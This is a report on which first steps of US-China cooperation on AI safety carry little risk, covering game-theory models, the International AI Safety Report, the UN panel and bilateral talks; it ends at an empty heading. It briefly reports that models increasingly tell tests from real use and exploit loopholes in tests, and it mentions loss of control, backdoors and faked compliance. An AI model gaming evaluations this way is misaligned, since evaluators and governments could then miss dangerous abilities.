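# International cooperation on AI safety: which first steps are low-risk

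## Why rival states might cooperate on AI safety, and what makes a first step low-risk

International cooperation on AI safety is work by governments, researchers and companies in different countries, together or in parallel, to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It ranges from shared scientific reports and joint tests of AI models to draft treaties that would limit what anyone may build. It is hardest between rivals such as the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The United States accuses China of extracting capabilities from American AI systems, and China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

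Both governments still face some dangers that neither can remove on its own, so people keep looking for a first step they could take together. A low-risk step is a form of cooperation that would do a state little harm even if the other side exploited it or dropped out. The term describes only the possible harm, so a low-risk step may also achieve very little.

### Dangers that cross borders

Misuse of AI for weapons can cross borders, while many other AI problems stay inside one country. A bank's own regulator, for example, can deal with software that turns down loan applicants unfairly. Weapons misuse is harder for one country to control, partly because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A law in one country does not reach the copies in another. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites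 an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Strict rules for American laboratories would not change that, and an engineered disease would also cross borders.

Cyberattacks can also spread damage through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander cite two scholars, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who say an attack that shut down large parts of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects similar to those of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States would feel those effects even if all its own networks were secure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists AI-enabled cyberattacks among the risks that no single actor can handle, because prevention needs norms and enforcement in many countries at once.

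Another shared risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Experts disagree about how likely this is. If it happened with a sufficiently powerful system, it would harm the developer's country and its rivals alike, and a state that halted its own laboratories would remove only its own share of the risk. Chinese official guidance now covers parts of this problem. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The framework is not binding law, but it does mean that the two sides increasingly worry about the same things, which is roughly the minimum needed for cooperation.

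### What cooperation means, and why rivals have tried it

People use "cooperation" for anything from a joint press release to a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides it into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals separately and in parallel. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about AI without setting up any joint effort to act on it. Collaboration means doing the work jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, ran a test together. Scholars of international relations do not agree on these terms, but the distinction matters for risk because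 collaboration usually brings the parties much closer to each other's people, machines and secrets.

Rival states have cooperated on strategic technology before, and Bucknall and colleagues sort their reasons into roughly four kinds. The most obvious is a danger that one state cannot manage alone. For instance, the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency because the criminals operate across borders.

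A state that leads in a technology sometimes wants its rival to be safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that block an unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, which made sharing easier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's research on when such transfers succeed. He found that more complex safety technologies require more technical contact and mutual trust to share, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. If this carries over to AI, a safety method that fits in a short published paper is far easier to share than one that makes sense only to engineers who know the model it protects.

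A third motive is to reduce uncertainty. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each could see something of what the others were doing, but no more than the treaty allowed. Modest arrangements like this, which aim to prevent misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities, are called confidence-building measures. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion piece, treats this as the whole purpose of American talks with China. Each side should learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. The piece also reports such suspicion in China, where a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could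 become another way to contain the country's technological rise.

Rivals also cooperate to share costs. The International Space Station combined American and Russian capabilities, and several powers share the enormous cost of the fusion project ITER. This motive seems weaker for AI safety, where much of the useful work is cheap compared with a space station, though it could matter for shared computing facilities.

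### Four ways a step can backfire

None of these motives makes a particular project safe for the states that join it. Bucknall and colleagues name four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on technical AI safety:

- **Advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere.** Safety research sometimes makes models more capable as well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that steers a model by people's judgements of its answers, is the standard example.
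- **Advancing the rival's capabilities in particular.** The weaker side may learn more than it contributes, a worry mainly for whichever state believes it leads.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** A joint study of how AI might attack power grids or other digital infrastructure could require each side to describe its own infrastructure.
- **Giving the rival an opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides later rely on, or misuse computers that the other side lent for the project.

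They then rate four areas of technical work against these risks. Verification research develops methods for checking that a party does what it has declared or agreed to do. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools. Evaluations are methods for measuring what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

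| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Opens the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

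Protocols carry the least risk because writing them mostly means codifying what everyone already knows. But states and companies have used standard-setting to push rules that favour themselves, so a participant can be disadvantaged even without outright sabotage.

Bucknall and colleagues also rate verification research favourably, since a method for confirming, say, how much computing power went into training a model need not make any model better. The remaining worry is that a partner who helps design the checking tool could build in a way to fake compliance, so they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Their rating applies only to research. Sending inspectors into a data centre would be riskier, because it could reveal the centre's hardware and security arrangements.

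Joint evaluations can reveal techniques that a rival could use to get more out of its own models. Testers use these techniques, called elicitation, to bring out a model's best performance when checking whether it could help with something dangerous. One early technique was to instruct the model to think step by step, which improved its results on many tasks. Tests on biological weapons or cyberattacks also require specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. Shared work on testing for false or biased answers avoids most of these problems. Sharing infrastructure is also risky, because computers bought for safety research can run other research just as well.

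Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and shared protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they add that this is no reason to avoid the harder two. Their ratings are expert judgements based on reasoning about each area and looking at precedents, without measurements or a numerical scale behind the labels. Several of the more favourable ratings also assume that the partners will avoid the sensitive parts of a topic. Because the paper leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, the ratings can help readers judge what risks a step might carry, but not whether it is worth taking.

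### How much trust a step needs

To decide that, a state needs the benefit and the cost together, plus some view of its partner. A small invented example shows how the three fit. Suppose a step brings a state a gain G if the partner keeps faith and a loss L if the partner does not, while staying out brings nothing either way. Call the chance of good faith p. On average the step is worth taking when

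p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

If G is 1 and the state would lose 9 from its partner's bad faith, it needs to be more than 90% confident in that partner (9 divided by 10). If it would lose only 0.25, it needs to be more than 20% confident (0.25 divided by 1.25). With the smaller loss, a government can sensibly go ahead with a partner it thinks will probably cheat. Low-risk steps are appealing because they require so little trust that even rivals may have enough.

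The numbers are made up, and no real government could fill in G or L with any precision. But the direction of the result is old and fairly secure. Robert Jervis used a simple game in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to show that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited, gain much from mutual cooperation, and expect the other side to cooperate. He also showed that cooperation is more likely when a state gains little by exploiting the other side, a condition the formula leaves out.

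### When trust is not enough

Without that item, the formula can fail, because it holds only if a state that trusts its partner prefers to keep faith in return. Suppose that cheating on a faithful partner brings 1.5, against 1 for keeping faith. A state that is 100% sure of its partner still does better by cheating, and since the partner faces the same payoffs, neither has reason to trust the other. More trust does not help unless something also makes cheating less attractive. If getting caught reduced the cheater's payoff by 2, for example, any chance of detection above 25% would make keeping faith the better choice.

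Much of the debate over whether the United States and China could ever restrain AI development is about whether their race is what game theorists call a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and holds back only for fear that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to cheat whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

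In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust dilemma. They argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would threaten even the winner, through war with a desperate rival, loss of control, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. If so, no state would want to race once it believed that the other was holding back. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back therefore gains a state 8 if the other side also holds back and loses it 1 if the other side races. By the same arithmetic as before, a state needs to be only about 11% confident (one in nine) that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on such an agreement could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

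*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposing view because it assumes different preferences. It models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety therefore falls behind if its rival continues. Because domination seems an immediate threat and misaligned AI a future one, both states cut safety to the minimum.

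Which of the two is right seems to depend on quantities that nobody knows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, varies these quantities in a model where two states each either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear loss of control enough, both pause without an agreement. If they fear it somewhat less, the outcome can depend on whether they trust each other. If they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are closely matched. In another case, the leading state would pause but the trailing state would race to overtake it. The outcome in the model depends on the danger that governments perceive, which can change.

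The incentive to cheat can also differ from one step to the next, which arguments about "the AI race" tend to obscure. The same two governments might have a strong incentive to cheat on a pause in development but little incentive to cheat on a shared definition of an AI incident.

Where the incentive to cheat is strong, the literature suggests that repeated dealings and checks on compliance can help states cooperate. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that states that deal with each other repeatedly can respond in kind to cooperation and cheating, provided they can tell which is happening. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI chips, argues that checks also make cheating less worthwhile, because a state whose cheating is noticed early has little time to build a large lead.

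But monitoring an agreement costs money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause that benefits both countries, though each would still like to cheat in secret. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up ever faster, and the monitoring has to become tighter. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start.

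Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, think the information it reveals is a larger obstacle. They think arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often gives the inspector sensitive information that threatens the inspected state's security.

In September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of slowing AI development together with China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, the Associated Press reported. This is a serious objection to an agreement to slow down, which needs trust or verification and perhaps both. It is a much weaker objection to a step where the possible loss is small and there is little to gain by cheating.

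Low-risk steps may not build much trust, however. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows in a formal model that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. By that logic, a step with almost no risk reveals almost nothing about the state that takes it, because a government planning to cheat later could take it too.

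## A shared scientific assessment: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring summary of published research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to reduce the danger. Rival governments nominate experts to comment on a single text, so they can collaborate without opening laboratories or handing over models. The United States and China both took part at first. The United States has since left, so the report also shows what can happen to a low-risk step when a major power withdraws.

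### How the report came about

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments there, including those of the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement that set no binding limits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount in the latest edition of the report that the declaration identified particular risks from the most capable, or "frontier", models, including misuse, control problems and cybersecurity. The governments also agreed to support a shared scientific assessment, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it.

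Governments that disagree about what to do may still accept the same account of the facts. An official in Beijing who wants to discuss biological misuse with one in Washington would then at least have a shared text to start from.

### Who writes it, and who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. Each country at the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the United Nations. Bengio picks the writers and a group of senior advisers. The panel meets at least twice during the work, and its members comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat, hosted by the British AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides the wording. A member who still disagrees with the near-final version can have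 the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

So governments choose who comments on the report, but they cannot block any of its text. In the 2026 edition, the panel likewise gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The writers also make no policy recommendations, which leaves governments with less to object to.

One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded objections at the back of the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). He found its tone too negative and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither the American nor the Chinese nominee recorded an objection, though this doesn't necessarily mean they agreed with the draft.

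### Which governments took part

The number of experts grew with each edition, while the number of countries fell by one in 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, joined after the interim edition.

| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel | United States on the panel | China on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Yes | Yes |
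| January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Yes | Yes |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | No | Yes |

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for both the interim edition and the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The United States changed presidents in January 2025, but the membership list of 4 July 2025, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, still includes a nominee from the Commerce Department, the lawyer Abby Warren. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list. Bengio said that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the government disliked the content or wanted to withdraw from international agreements.

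A government's backing is weak evidence that it agrees with the report, because every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of its supporting governments. China's place on the panel shows that it is willing to take part, but not that it accepts the findings.

American scientists and companies stayed involved after their government left. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. On the Chinese side, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, was one of the writers. No Chinese AI developer reviewed the 2026 edition, though Zhipu had reviewed the previous one. This seems a real loss, since developers know things about their own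 models that aren't in published papers.

### What the 2026 edition found

Some of the findings give rival governments a reason to talk. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models do help, and Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to tell how far the need for materials still holds novices back. But the governments cannot easily dismiss a danger that the developers' own tests could not rule out.

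The International AI Safety Report also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This makes cooperation harder because, under any agreement that relies on test results, a state could mistakenly report in good faith that a model has no dangerous abilities.

The experts disagree on many points. Progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and four OECD scenarios in the edition cover this range. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. These disagreements matter for cooperation because a government that expects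 a plateau has little reason to accept limits now, while one that expects acceleration may not want to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be ineffective or harmful but conclusive evidence may arrive too late.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did well on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep the new results in mind. The team has since published shorter updates between editions, but the 2026 edition still covers only evidence from before December 2025.

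Researchers have also tried to agree on what to study next. In April 2025 scientists from the United States, China and other countries met in Singapore and later published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which builds on Bengio's report. The Consensus sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Agreeing on priorities is closer to coordination, since each country can work through the list by itself.

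### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel, with a wider remit and broader membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from any one country, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats.

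The panel produces one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. Its mandate excludes military uses. The resolution does not call for governments to approve the text, but they can question the panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments receive the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The same resolution created this yearly meeting, where governments, companies and others discuss AI policy for up to two days. The Dialogue has no power to make rules, and its co-chairs write a summary of each session.

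The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, though the United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later it did ask for a vote, on the appointment of the 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the result as 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. China asked the panel to make capacity-building, mostly help for poorer countries,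 a core issue. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert's links to a state-owned bank.

The American representative called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said, in remarks reported by Inquirer Plus, that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she complained that the selection had not been transparent. Her point about authority is weak against the panel alone, which can only publish. It is stronger against the two bodies together, because a report that frames the problem could shape what governments later propose at the Dialogue.

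The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It covers seven domains, from AI science to culture and child safety. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks, partly to avoid duplicating this work. The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A worldwide panel may be fairer than a small one, but it will have trouble influencing frontier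 development without the US and Chinese governments.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so any agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully separate teams would be.

### What line-by-line approval would change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives governments much more control over wording than the International AI Safety Report does. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates must approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying research, so delegates can soften or drop a sentence more easily than they can make it false.

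A government that has accepted every line of the summary cannot easily dismiss the science as someone else's opinion in a negotiation. But line-by-line approval is slow and can make the text less direct, because one determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others agree to soften it. The delay would be a problem for AI, where a text can be out of date before it is published.

The American withdrawal illustrates the trade-off. If Bengio's report had needed approval from every government, the United States could have blocked the 2026 edition or bargained over its contents. Instead, it could only leave, and the report was published anyway. But the United States now has no duty to defend or even acknowledge the findings, whereas line-by-line approval might have committed it to a weaker version.

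The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something in between. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it, or amend its wording, by a two-thirds majority. In a council of 30, for example, it would take 11 members to block a change, so no single government would have a veto. But the majority could then outvote both the United States and China, leaving the report without the approval of the two governments that matter most for frontier AI.

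### What the step risks, and what it has changed

The four risks of technical cooperation between rivals are all small for the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises research that anyone can already read, so it is unlikely to give a rival new capabilities, and there is no shared software or hardware to sabotage. A panel member's comments might reveal what a government worries about, but members can keep sensitive points to themselves.

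Politics is the more likely source of trouble. Britain owns the copyright and hosts the secretariat, so a critic could call the report a British project. The UK government (2025) has agreed to continue this arrangement until the report finds a long-term international home. The Chair has the final say over the text, which protects it from governments that want to soften it but also makes the report depend heavily on one person. A government that thinks Bengio is too worried about AI could use that as an excuse to ignore the whole report.

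A government loses almost nothing by ignoring the report. When the United States left, the other participants lost some prestige and an important reader, but no secrets or military advantage. In the previous section's formula, the loss L was close to zero, but the gain G is harder to find.

Governments have circulated the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page presents the findings to the public, and Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, sent the 2025 edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Neither is a change of policy. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary risk management practices into legal requirements, but the timing alone does not show that the report contributed. Any causal link would be hard to prove, because the report makes no recommendations that could be traced into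 a law.

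## Government talks: the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

A shared scientific report gives American and Chinese officials something to discuss, but before 2026 their governments had held little more than one official meeting on AI. They then agreed to a continuing dialogue. Talks seem to be a low-risk step because each government decides what its delegates say and can stop at any time. The two governments have not settled what the talks are for, and American experts disagree about it.

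### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The early meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, dealt with military uses of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame mismatched delegations for how disappointingly it went. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. This is an American account, and the Chinese participants may remember the meeting differently. Still, technical experts will learn little about how the other side tests its models if nobody in its delegation has tested one.

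Talks resumed only after President Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that China at first suspected the announcement was hype or an excuse to deny it access. Beijing then began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed.

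After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

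On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

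### What each government says they agreed

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol on best practices, to keep AI models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and an incident channel | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and an incident channel |
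| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No written readout shortly after the meeting | Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for human control of AI, with no mention of the dialogue |

The two governments' September accounts match most closely. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two results as the White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House added that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI. This probably matters little, since officials can talk productively while using different names. The May accounts differed more, because keeping models away from criminals and terrorists is a narrow purpose, while a dialogue on AI could cover almost anything.

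The available account of the Shenzhen meeting is mainly the Chinese one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Доналд Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that closely resembles the Chinese account, adds that Trump favoured wider cooperation on farm goods, energy and AI. The White House had not released a readout when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared shortly after the meeting, and it is unclear whether it released one later. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

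It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. According to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. No public report seems to confirm that the session took place, though officials could have met without announcing it. The dialogue has met at least once if the New York talks count, but if it began only with the Washington agreement, there is no public evidence that it has met at all.

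The two sides may also want different things from the talks. People on the Chinese negotiating side said that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific questions in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The post suggests that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also proposes rules on reporting incidents, including what happens if a side fails to report one, and a larger role for other countries. Bessent placed more emphasis on testing before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri also focuses on the period before release, but he proposes discussing what developers must do, which goes further than comparing what they already do.

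The governments also differ on how the dialogue fits with wider diplomacy. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that in September a reporter asked Guo whether China had moved towards the American model by agreeing to two-way talks. He replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". So China can treat the dialogue as a supplement to a UN process that the United States does not want.

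### Common ground on paper

Governments that want different agendas for talks may still share many worries. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared worries in 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They read the documents in the original languages and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people.

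The researchers read each document line by line and tagged passages by the risk mentioned and the approach to governance described, using categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University classification of AI policy documents. They rated how far the two countries' positions overlapped in each category. Strong overlap meant consistent agreement, moderate meant partial agreement with notable differences, and weak meant the two sides understood or emphasised the issue in fundamentally different ways. Two authors rated each case separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

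Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap between the United States and China on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. They overlapped strongly on the danger of telling users too little about an AI system. A framework from the American National Institute of Standards and Technology treats transparency as a foundation for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires certain disclosures about models. The two countries also had strong or moderate overlap on making systems reliable and on giving many kinds of people and organisations a say in governance.

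The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not formally measure how consistently different people coded the same text. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, although the number of passages from each country was more even. Better coding would still not show whether two governments that describe a danger in nearly the same words agree on how much they would give up to reduce it.

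The American half of the evidence has also aged. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and finished their analysis before Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, one of their richest American sources. They expected much continuity, including export controls on chips and some willingness to negotiate with China. They saw the clearest change in language, such as Vice President JD Vance's statement that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Biden's order had called for testing AI systems before deployment, and Bessent's 2026 speech returned to that subject, so at least this common ground seems to have survived. A new comparison would be needed to tell whether the rest has.

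### What they could exchange without giving much away

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the dialogue cover a short list of risks that experts can treat as technical problems. The list includes cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. For each risk, the governments could compare their lists of dangers, their methods for testing models, and their ways of reducing the danger.

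Each of these has parts that a government can share freely and parts that it would want to keep. The general method is usually harmless, and the trouble tends to be in the details:

| What they exchange | Usually safe to share | Could reveal weaknesses or secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk lists | Categories, definitions and grades of severity | Which of a country's own systems are most exposed, and what its spies know about attackers |
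| Testing methods | How to design a test and report the results, and tests for false or unreliable answers | Exact questions about weapons, ways to bring out a model's full abilities, and results for unreleased models |
| Mitigation methods | Published training methods, procedures for releasing a model in stages, and general ways to confine it | How a particular filter recognises misuse, how a laboratory protects its models, and unpublished training methods |

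For example, the governments could agree that an AI attack on a power grid belongs in the most serious category without revealing which of their own substations lack protection.

Sharing exact test questions is risky because questions about biological weapons can contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who has the questions can also train a model to give reassuring answers to them, which makes the test much less informative. Sharing a description of how testers choose questions and score answers carries less of both risks.

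When discussing mitigation, a government can say that its developers use filters to block requests about dangerous pathogens, but explaining exactly how a filter recognises those requests would help people get past it. The stronger side may also withhold unpublished safety training methods, since some of them make models more capable.

A list of the vulnerabilities that Mythos found would have the most immediate value, but it may be among the hardest items to share. It would help Chinese companies repair their systems, and it would also let anyone who had it attack systems that nobody had repaired yet. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help organisations defend themselves against such attacks. The project has grown to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy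 and Schonander would leave access to American models off the agenda.

Security for open-weight models is an easier subject. Users can change these models without the developer's knowledge, so safeguards built in before release may not last. MacCarthy and Schonander call this an unsolved technical problem and think both countries would benefit from working on it together. But they warn the United States against pressing China in the talks to restrict its open models, because China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

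Much of what is safe to share is already public, so the main reason for officials to meet is probably to ask about what the documents leave out. A published test may show how to score a model but not what score would lead a government to intervene, or which agency would decide. Officials can answer such questions in general terms without revealing secrets.

Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from different countries, can help identify which questions are acceptable, since participants do not speak for their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in such a dialogue on AI and national security to discuss prospects for official talks, including shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

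### Whether to exchange, prepare or bargain

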